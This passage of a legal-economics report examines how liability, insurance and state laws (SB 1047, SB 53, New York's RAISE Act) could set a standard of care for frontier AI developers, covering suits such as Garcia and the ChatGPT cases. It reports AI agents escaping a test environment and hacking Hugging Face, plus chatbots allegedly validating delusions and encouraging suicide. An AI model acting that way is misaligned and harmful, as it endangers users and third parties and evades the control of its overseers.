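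Hindsight does limited damage to care in this model. If it led juries to find against every firm that had an accident, each firm would bear all the harm it caused and would spend 8 on care. But firms would also pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented, and some might give up the activity. Ball recalls that in the 1980s vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care providers and town governments struggled to afford or even obtain liability insurance, which he attributes to uncertainty about what courts would do.

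Studies of medicine offer some evidence of excessive care. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan reported that limits on malpractice liability in American states reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial rise in deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering treatment that did little for patients. However, the study measured the effect of liability as a whole and could not isolate the part due to uncertainty about what the law required.

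Firms generally dislike vague duties, even when the vagueness might help them avoid liability. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, explain that more uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to disapprove of whatever a firm does, and that the firm can recover little of the resulting loss by changing its conduct. Large companies will therefore accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, compliance also tends to be higher when uncertainty is lower, while the market for legal advice tends to erode it over time.

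### Shavell's four factors

Kaplow's figures assume that somebody will bring a case and that the loser can pay. The Harvard economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, dropped both assumptions. He named four things that should determine whether a legislature leaves a danger to lawsuits or has a regulator control it beforehand:

1. **Knowledge.** A man felling a tree in his garden knows more than any official about the tree and his neighbour's garage. Specialists may know more than a firm about a chemical that causes cancer.
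2. **Ability to pay.** A firm has no financial reason to avoid the part of a loss that exceeds its assets.
3. **Chance of a lawsuit.** Victims may not sue if the harm took decades to appear, if they cannot trace it to anyone, or if each of them lost too little to justify a lawyer.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts cost money only after harm, whereas a regulator also has to inspect firms that would never have hurt anyone.

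The last factor favours lawsuits, as the first usually does, and the other two favour regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) illustrates the trade-off with firms that could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each firm knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and must set one rule for all of them. The best single rule requires each firm to spend $86 on care, although the least dangerous firm ought to spend about $69 and the most dangerous about $92. Liability makes each firm consider its own risk, but the incentive weakens as firms get poorer or lawsuits become less likely.

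| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better method if used alone | Best minimum spending if firms also face lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Lawsuits | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Lawsuits | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86 |

In the first two rows, the best arrangement combines a modest compulsory minimum with liability, which leads the more dangerous firms to do more than the minimum. Shavell noted that the law already broadly works this way. In the last row, the threat of a lawsuit is so weak that no firm would do more than the rule requires, so liability adds nothing.

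### Disasters larger than the firm

Rare disasters put a firm well beyond the last row of that table. The precaution in the earlier example costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. It prevents $8 million of expected harm a year, so the Hand formula requires it. But a firm with $200 million in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution is worth $1.6 million a year to the firm, which saves money by leaving it out. The precaution pays for itself only if the firm has at least $250 million at stake, or $500 million if victims have only an even chance of proving their case. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm instead, the precaution would prevent ten times as much expected harm, but the firm's incentive would not change.

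Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Ordinary losses can put a small firm in that position. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) makes this argument about start-ups that sell AI legal services. Large firms become judgment-proof only in a catastrophe.

The economist Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990, however, that care costs a nearly insolvent firm less than it seems to, because some of the money it spends would otherwise have gone to victims. When accidents are likely, this can offset much of the problem. In the example, the saving is about $4,000 a year, which is the $2 million multiplied by the remaining 1-in-500 chance of an accident.

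The evidence on insolvency is better than the evidence on uncertainty. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites two studies of environmental harm. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small companies multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability for slow-developing diseases grew, which suggests that large firms were moving dangerous work into businesses with few assets to lose. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that when Texas made oil and gas producers buy financial cover for environmental damage, some producers, which tended to have poor environmental records, left the industry at once. Pollution fell sharply among those that remained. Both studies support the theory of insolvency, but they cover fairly frequent harms that researchers can count, so they don't test it on catastrophes.

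Texas's remedy works because a premium turns a remote loss into a yearly bill. If an insurer covered the whole $1 billion and priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut the firm's premium by about $8 million, so the firm would willingly spend $2 million on it. The insurer then also helps specify the duty, because it decides which precautions earn a discount. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks this could suit catastrophic risks if legislators made insurance compulsory and encouraged a specialised insurer to form. Critics point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or rewarded box-ticking. A shortage of past accidents is a problem here too, because an insurer without claims to study may have little idea whether the chance of a loss is 1 in 100 or 1 in 500.

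Nuclear power has the longest record with this approach. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor owners have to carry insurance and, if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, contribute to a common fund. An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes a similar scheme for AI developers, with a cap on liability set well above what a developer could pay alone. Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect, so a higher cap backed by insurance would leave them better off, even if it looks like a favour to the industry.

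If a disaster might leave nobody to collect payment, the money has to be available beforehand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of competing AI developers, notes that after an existential catastrophe "there will be no one alive to pay out". It proposes that developers deposit capital before releasing a system and forfeit it for a measurable breach that comes before any catastrophe, such as releasing the system without an independent safety certificate. Someone would have to specify in advance what the certificate requires.

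### Learning without a run of cases

Insurance can supply the missing money, but it does not establish what careful conduct is. Courts learn that from repeated accidents, and if each of ten firms has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, one will happen about once a century. By Kaplow's arithmetic, the savings on trials would never pay for a rule. But those ten firms may make hundreds of decisions about the danger every year, with a lawyer advising on many of them, so savings on legal advice could pay for the rule within a year or two.

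The one trial that does take place may provide poor guidance. An explosion can destroy the records and kill the people who saw what went wrong. When a disease appears decades later, a doctor often cannot tell whether the victim's lung cancer, for example, came from the workplace, from X-rays or from neither.

A regulator can act before a trial, but it costs money every year. Suppose ten firms have $200 million each and would otherwise omit the $2 million precaution. Making all of them adopt it would save the public $80 million a year in expected harm for $20 million of spending, so an agency that achieved this would be worth up to $60 million a year. This assumes the agency picks the right precaution. Officials have seen no more of these disasters than judges have, though they can study near misses.

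### When a standard is still better

Defenders of standards usually reply that standards keep up with new technology while rules become outdated. Having to update a rule also raises its cost. If officials have to rewrite the $10 million rule every five years, it needs 12 trials or 250 decisions in each five-year period to be worth having. In a field that changes every few months, the rule might be out of date before officials finished writing it.

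The argument that standards adapt over time is weaker for disasters than for ordinary accidents. A standard adapts publicly only when somebody decides a case, and disasters produce few cases. Without them, each firm decides for itself what the standard requires, based on what it thinks it can afford, and a firm that could not pay the damages has little reason to update that view.

Firms may also know far more than the officials who regulate them, particularly about a technology they invented. Shavell's single rule of $86 illustrates the loss when a regulator doesn't know how firms differ. But an extension of his model shows that it would be wrong to leave everything to the better-informed firms, because a regulator can know about a danger common to the whole industry that individual firms underestimate. Officials can also learn some of what firms know by requiring them to disclose it, as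 Britain does with its offshore safety cases.

A mistaken rule can also be as good as an uncertain standard. In the example of the two courts, a rule that mistakenly required spending of 4 would cost society 14, the same as the erratic court, and one that required 9 would cost 13.8, the same as the responsive court. Both rules would also save on legal advice. But a rule that required nothing and protected firms from lawsuits would cost society 20.

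That last possibility is a reason to keep liability alongside a rule, as Shavell recommended for most dangers. A regulator can then set a low minimum and rely on the fear of lawsuits to push firms further. If a disaster would cause damages several times what the firm could pay, the regulator cannot rely on that fear and has to set the minimum as if nobody would ever sue.

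## Negligence claims against AI developers

People injured by an AI model can already sue the company that trained it, because the general duty of reasonable care covers AI developers. But as of December 2026, no jury had decided what that duty requires of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models.

### What a claimant would have to prove

According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a developer owes a duty of care to everyone its work foreseeably endangers, including people who have never used its products. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. A similar escape happened in July 2026, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*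 (Athrappully, 2026), when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The duty of care reliably covers bodily injury and damage to property, but it covers financial loss and emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) imagines a model that keeps breaking into a company's database without damaging anything. The company spends heavily to understand the threat but cannot recover that money in negligence. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. New York's highest court took a comparable step in 2023, when it let a charity sue an investment bank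 for carelessly supervising an employee who had committed fraud.

To show breach, the claimant names an untaken precaution, and there are candidates at every stage of a developer's work.

| Stage | Precaution a claimant could name | Developer's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Leave material on cyberattacks out of the training data | The attacker could have learned it elsewhere |
| Testing | Test a model that can hack only on a network with no route to the internet | Such a test would have missed what the model can really do |
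| Security | Let fewer employees copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work | A determined thief would have got them anyway |
| Release | Stop a conversation about suicide and direct the user to human help | The user was already in danger for other reasons |

In three of those answers, the developer disputes causation. The claimant must show that the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If a better filter would have stopped three in ten of the criminals who misuse a model, each victim loses, because the filter would probably not have stopped that victim's attacker. The developer then pays nothing for omitting a precaution that would have prevented 30 per cent of the harm. Many victims won't sue at all, since someone who loses money to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI.

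When a criminal misuses a model, the court also asks whether the developer could have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that developers' own public warnings make foreseeability easier to prove, though some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable crimes. A 2025 California law bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

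### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders, in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the company lacked safeguards against such dependence and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself.

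In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead, including negligence. According to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), she treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design, and was not prepared to hold that its output was speech protected by the Constitution. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway did not have to decide which safeguards a careful company would have had.

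A jury would have decided that, but the case settled first. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims" (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). The defendants also settled four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not available (Duffy 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Character.AI had announced in autumn 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The lawsuits may well have contributed to that decision, but other companies cannot tell from the settlements whether reasonable care required it. Later claimants may also find little money to collect, since Character.AI has declared bankruptcy (Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

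### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the other ChatGPT suits

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods. Other families also sued, and in February 2026 the court coordinated twelve such cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion that led to this order. The motion covered eight of the cases, five of them over the deaths of users aged 16 to 48.

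The claimants say that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to please its users, so that it went along with delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without enough safety testing. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" rather than a product. If the judge agrees, the product defect claims will fail, and the families will depend more on negligence.

In four of the eight cases the families also rely on negligence per se, citing a section of California's penal code against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. If that section applied, jurors would not have to decide what a careful developer would do. But legislators wrote it to cover people who act deliberately, and a court may find that it does not apply to a company whose software encouraged suicide.

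A jury would decide whether OpenAI was careless, and a settlement before the verdict would leave that question open, as it did in *Garcia*. A judge will decide whether ChatGPT is a product and whether the Constitution protects its output. Those are questions of law, so an appeals court's answers could bind trial judges across California even without a jury verdict.

The families were still fighting the case in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted four new private suits filed there on a single day in October, and the organisation behind the suits expected them to join the existing group of cases.

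One coordinated case concerns a victim who was not the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt the federal suit, reasoning that whether the model's design caused her death is a different question from whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Two juries could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same conversations.

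OpenAI is trying to stop another group of claims before they reach a jury. Victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued it in a federal court in Florida. OpenAI argued in October that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their suits, and by late November OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the judge agrees, other developers will cite the ruling in cases where a criminal used their models, though it would not bind other courts.

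### The suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They relied on California's unfair competition law, section 17200 of the business code, and did not claim damages for negligence. They asked the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one. According to Athrappully, they argued that the companies' conduct violates California's policies on safe frontier AI, public nuisance and the security of computer systems.

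Under *Nationwide Biweekly*, the judge will decide this case without a jury. Other companies could learn from the judge's reasons, but the nonprofits have not asked the court to define careful development. The order they want would make the companies stop, whatever precautions they had taken.

They face several obstacles. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association. California judges may also decline to apply the law when doing so would require them to make complex economic policy, as a freeze on five of the world's leading AI companies seems to. To order a freeze, a judge would also need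 a test for "more capable", or the order could fail for vagueness, as the one against LabMD did.

The companies could also settle by promising particular safeguards. Those promises would bind only the companies that made them, and there would be no ruling that the law required the safeguards.

State governments are asking for similar orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and its requests include a ruling that the company breached its duty of care to the state's consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order against developing self-improving models unless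 the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, so a judge could rule for them without deciding how carefully it built its models.

### When the malfunction is the evidence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers. Product liability covers things that companies sell or distribute, so it may not help when a developer uses a dangerous model internally or lets someone steal it. Negligence covers both cases, and it lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers.

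He accepts that carelessness will be expensive for claimants to prove. Few people understand how frontier models work, and many who do have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access to models. He therefore proposes a behavioural malfunction doctrine, under which a jury could find for a claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already let juries infer carelessness from some accidents, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

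Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction. Courts could ask whether the model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, whether it violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it acted against the developer's specific intentions. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would probably meet all three tests.

The doctrine could determine whether a family sues at all. Suppose a claim is worth $1 million and has a 50% chance of succeeding, and experts and lawyers would cost $600,000. The family would expect to lose $100,000 by suing. If the doctrine cut the cost to $200,000, the family would expect to gain $300,000 and could also demand more in a settlement.

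More cases would reach juries, but each verdict would give other developers less guidance, because jurors could find a developer careless without identifying anything it should have done. British jurors can similarly convict an employer without agreeing on which precaution it omitted. The doctrine would also help plaintiffs less in misuse cases, because a model that follows a criminal's instructions may be working exactly as its developer intended.

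### Does liability discourage firms from looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan doubts that any form of liability is enough by itself. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and investigating a danger creates evidence for people who may sue them, as American car makers and Pretty Polly found. A developer that already expects a ruinous judgment may also take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive it.

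Developers have kept publishing alarming findings despite the threat of lawsuits. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Claimants do use what companies disclose. The eight states cited OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and the nonprofits cited Anthropic's statement to securities regulators that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. But outsiders cannot tell how many tests companies have skipped on their lawyers' advice.

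Ramakrishnan proposes that legislators impose extra damages on a developer that harmed someone and had not looked for or disclosed the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan also proposes penalising a developer after a catastrophe, and making its directors personally liable, if it omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the disaster.

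That last proposal would set the standard of care by the most careful competitor, so it is much stricter than the ordinary rule on custom. It would give every developer a reason to watch the others. But a precaution that is sensible for one model might be pointless for another, and developers might hesitate to try expensive safeguards in public if that could make them compulsory for everyone.

In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that accident law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He writes that highly dangerous capabilities have since begun to emerge. He now thinks AI urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs and gives independent parties the power to check how developers investigate their risks.

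### Strict liability and punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil would prefer strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was. Courts would not have to decide what care required, and the developer would have to work out for itself which precautions are worth their cost. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a town. They might extend it to frontier AI, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add to the list and do not usually apply the rule to dangerous objects that have left the defendant's control.

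Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would lead developers to withhold useful models. Suppose that releasing a model would bring the public $100 million of benefits, of which the developer would earn $20 million, and that criminals would do $30 million of harm with it despite every reasonable safeguard. Society would gain $70 million from the release. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it. Under negligence it would release the model, and the victims would bear the $30 million loss. The objection assumes that developers earn little of the benefit they create, which is plausible for a tool that finds security flaws in widely used software but less so for a companion chatbot.

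Weil proposes punitive damages to account for the risk of disasters that a developer could not pay for. A court would add them to the award for a smaller accident that might have been much worse, even if nobody had acted recklessly. For example, suppose a model causes $10 million of harm, and the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion. If the developer could pay only $20 billion, it has no financial reason to avoid the other $80 billion. The court would add a thousandth of that, $80 million, to the $10 million.

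This method avoids asking about precautions, but somebody still has to estimate the chance of disaster. At 1 in 10,000 the extra award would be $8 million, and at 1 in 100 it would be $800 million. Experts may disagree by more than a factor of 100, and jurors would be estimating soon after a frightening accident. The larger award might not survive an appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It lets courts also consider harm that was likely to follow, but a disaster with a 1-in-100 chance was not likely.

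### Ball's objection to judges and juries

The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has pointed out that injury suits rarely produce findings, objects to leaving highly technical decisions to judges and randomly chosen jurors. He doubts that the threat of liability makes companies safer, and thinks lawyers would stretch a law about catastrophes to cover ordinary business. He would let contracts govern most harm to customers and give developers that follow recognised private standards protection from many lawsuits.

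Contracts cannot deal with injuries to people who aren't party to them, so OpenAI's terms of service with Soelberg could not have waived his mother's claim. If developers are protected for following private standards that they write themselves, they will in effect decide how much care they owe everyone else, and they have a financial interest in that decision. Under present law, a jury can find an industry's standard too low. The case for removing that power is stronger if a public body has approved the standard.

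Ball's doubts about jurors are more convincing for claims about security than for claims about what a chatbot says. Jurors can form a sensible view of how a chatbot should respond to a 16-year-old who writes about suicide. They are much less likely to know whether a test network was secure enough for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, and the experts who could tell them may have ties to the industry. A judge sitting alone would need the same experts. So Ball's objection supports a specialist regulator for questions about containment and security, but gives little reason to keep the ChatGPT cases from a jury.

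### Voluntary frameworks and the standard of care

Most frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the safeguards they promise to apply. Many have also made commitments to governments. Some lawyers argue that these frameworks and commitments are already shaping what the law requires, because courts treat a failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of carelessness. A claimant could point to a precaution that the developer promised in its own framework but did not take.

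Ramakrishnan goes further and suggests that developers that promised governments they would guard against certain dangers should not be able to deny owing a duty to do so. He concedes that this extends the usual doctrine, under which the person suing must have relied on the promise. Here, governments plausibly relied on it by not regulating sooner.

Developers' safety frameworks have limits as a standard of care. American courts often let jurors hear that a company broke its own safety policy, but do not treat the breach as conclusive proof of negligence, partly because companies would otherwise write weaker policies. A developer that kept every promise in its framework could still lose, as the owners of the tugs without working radios did in *The T. J. Hooper*. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is also no more specific than a duty to take "reasonable" care.

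Claimants have started to use these promises in another way. The eight states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research as part of their evidence that the company put up a façade of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Such a claim punishes a company for breaking its promise, so it would not work against a rival that made no promise.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of negligence law American judges often follow, may eventually offer a more general answer. In 2024 it began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The project is to produce principles that advise courts, legislators and agencies but bind nobody unless a court or legislature adopts them. The institute took more than a decade to finish its 2010 summary of negligence law. At that pace, the ChatGPT cases will probably end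 before judges can consult the principles.

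## State frontier AI laws and the removal of reasonable care

Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill that would have written into statute a frontier developer's duty to avoid unreasonable danger. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024, and New York's governor agreed in 2025 to sign hers only if legislators replaced its central duty. Both states now require the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules.

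### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million.

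An early draft of SB 1047 gave the state a large part in specifying the duty. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a new Frontier Model Division would have issued standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks", and developers of potentially dangerous models would have had to implement them. The division would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by these AI models. A developer could have avoided most of the requirements by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably rule out that its model had a hazardous capability.

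Developers had to decide whether they could certify a model for the exemption before they trained it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a company has to train a model to find out what it can do. The complaint was overstated, since a developer that could not certify its model could still train it with safeguards in place. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the exemption confusing and removed it in June, according to its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The committee also tightened the limit on release. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee worried that this arguably required them only to try their best.

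After the June amendments to SB 1047, a developer's written safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. In August Wiener replaced those words with "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave in unexpected ways and that nobody can foresee every harm. He also wrote that reasonable care is the most common standard in accident law.

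The difference between the two phrases would matter most to a developer that did its best and failed. Suppose a company runs every test experts recommend, the tests miss a dangerous capability, and a criminal uses it. Under the June wording, the company would have had to argue that its protocol had provided reasonable assurance of a result it did not achieve. Under the August wording, it could cite the tests in its defense.

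The August amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, along with the plan for jury instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that the changes were meant to make the bill more palatable to the industry. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that Wiener acknowledged many of them responded to concerns from Anthropic and other companies, and that some experts thought the changes weakened the bill.

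### Who would have specified the duty under SB 1047

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The main duties were in section 22603, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before training a model, a developer had to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Before releasing it, the developer had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards". A separate provision barred release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

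That last provision depended on how dangerous the model was and did not mention care. A developer that tested conscientiously but missed something could therefore have met the first two duties and still broken the third. A court could have avoided that result by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time, but the bill did not say whether courts should do so.

The developer would have been the first to specify what the duty required, in its safety and security protocol. It would have had to choose protections that would amount to reasonable care if they worked, and to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed them.

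From 2026 an independent auditor would have examined each developer every year and reported any failure to comply with section 22603. Since that section required reasonable care, the auditor would have had to judge what reasonable care involved. California's Government Operations Agency would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first audits might have taken place before any rules existed.

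The agency would also have had to publish guidance every year from 2027, including "more specific components of, or requirements under, the duties" in section 22603. A nine-member board with experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety would have approved it. Developers would only have had to consider this guidance, along with industry best practices and federal advice, so it would have had less legal force than a British approved code of practice.

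The final decision belonged to a court, if California's attorney general sued. The bill listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. The quality of its safety and security protocol.
2. How faithfully it had followed the protocol.
3. Whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models.
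4. The quality and rigour of its work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risk of critical harm.

The third consideration treated industry practice as relevant but not decisive evidence, as American negligence law does. Because there were so few frontier developers, one company's unusually good protocol could have raised what a court expected of the others. If all of them had been careless, comparing them would not have exposed it, and the court would have had to rely on the other three considerations.

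Supporters argued that developers already owed reasonable care under accident law and that the bill "provides more clarity", in the words of the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. The bill would have clarified what evidence a court would examine, but not how much testing was enough. The supporters' summary presents developers' freedom to choose their own methods as a virtue.

The bill also did not settle whether a judge or a jury would weigh the considerations. It let the attorney general seek damages as well as penalties in a suit about whether a company had been careful. Such a suit looks more like a negligence case than the mortgage advertising suit in *Nationwide Biweekly* did, so developers would probably have had a stronger claim to a jury.

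### What California could have punished before harm

The bill limited fines mainly to violations that had already done damage. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a developer's violation caused death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. Calvin wrote that the August amendments added the limit to answer fears of "premature enforcement".

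A developer that tested too little but was lucky would therefore have paid nothing. The attorney general could still have asked a judge for an injunction against any violation. But Calvin noted that California judges grant injunctions only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. An injunction would also have needed to be more specific than the order vacated in *LabMD*.

Courts would thus have defined the duty mostly after a disaster or a near miss, and perhaps not for decades. Until then, developers and their auditors would have decided what reasonable care required, with advice from the state.

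### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints, he wrote that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards" to large models whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. He did not object to a duty of care itself, and he wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences.

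Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to recommend an approach. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency. The group reasoned that developers know the most about their models' risks, and cited the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. On this view, the state should first make developers disclose what they know, and can decide later what else to require.

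Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Most of its requirements apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group earned over $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and protects the model's weights from theft.

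SB 53 does not require the company's approach to be adequate or forbid the release of a dangerous model. The idea of care remains only in the introductory findings, where legislators wrote that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Findings explain why a legislature acted, but they do not create a duty that the attorney general can enforce.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about its risks. The violation need not have caused any injury, so the state can fine a company earlier than it could have under SB 1047, though for a narrower set of failures and usually for much less money.

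To satisfy opponents, legislators had already cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill, along with civil society groups, unions and AI safety organisations. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted further amendments. The committee described the bill's design as "very light-touch".

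### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

While California was moving towards disclosure, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025. The central provision of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Developers also had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk before deployment.

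The bill did not use the phrase "reasonable care", but someone would have had to answer much the same question. When a criminal had used the model, the bill's definition of critical harm covered the damage only if the developer could have foreseen the crime and could reasonably have prevented or reduced the damage through a different design, better security or better safety protocols.

SB 1047 supplemented its duty with auditors, official guidance and a list of factors for courts to consider. The New York bill had none of these, so after the developer wrote its protocol, only a court could have said which risks were unreasonable. Yet the attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones without showing that anyone had been hurt or was in imminent danger. New York could therefore have punished a careless release before a disaster, which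 California's bill allowed only in an emergency. But a company could also have faced a very large fine over a risk that never materialised, under a phrase that no court or agency had yet explained.

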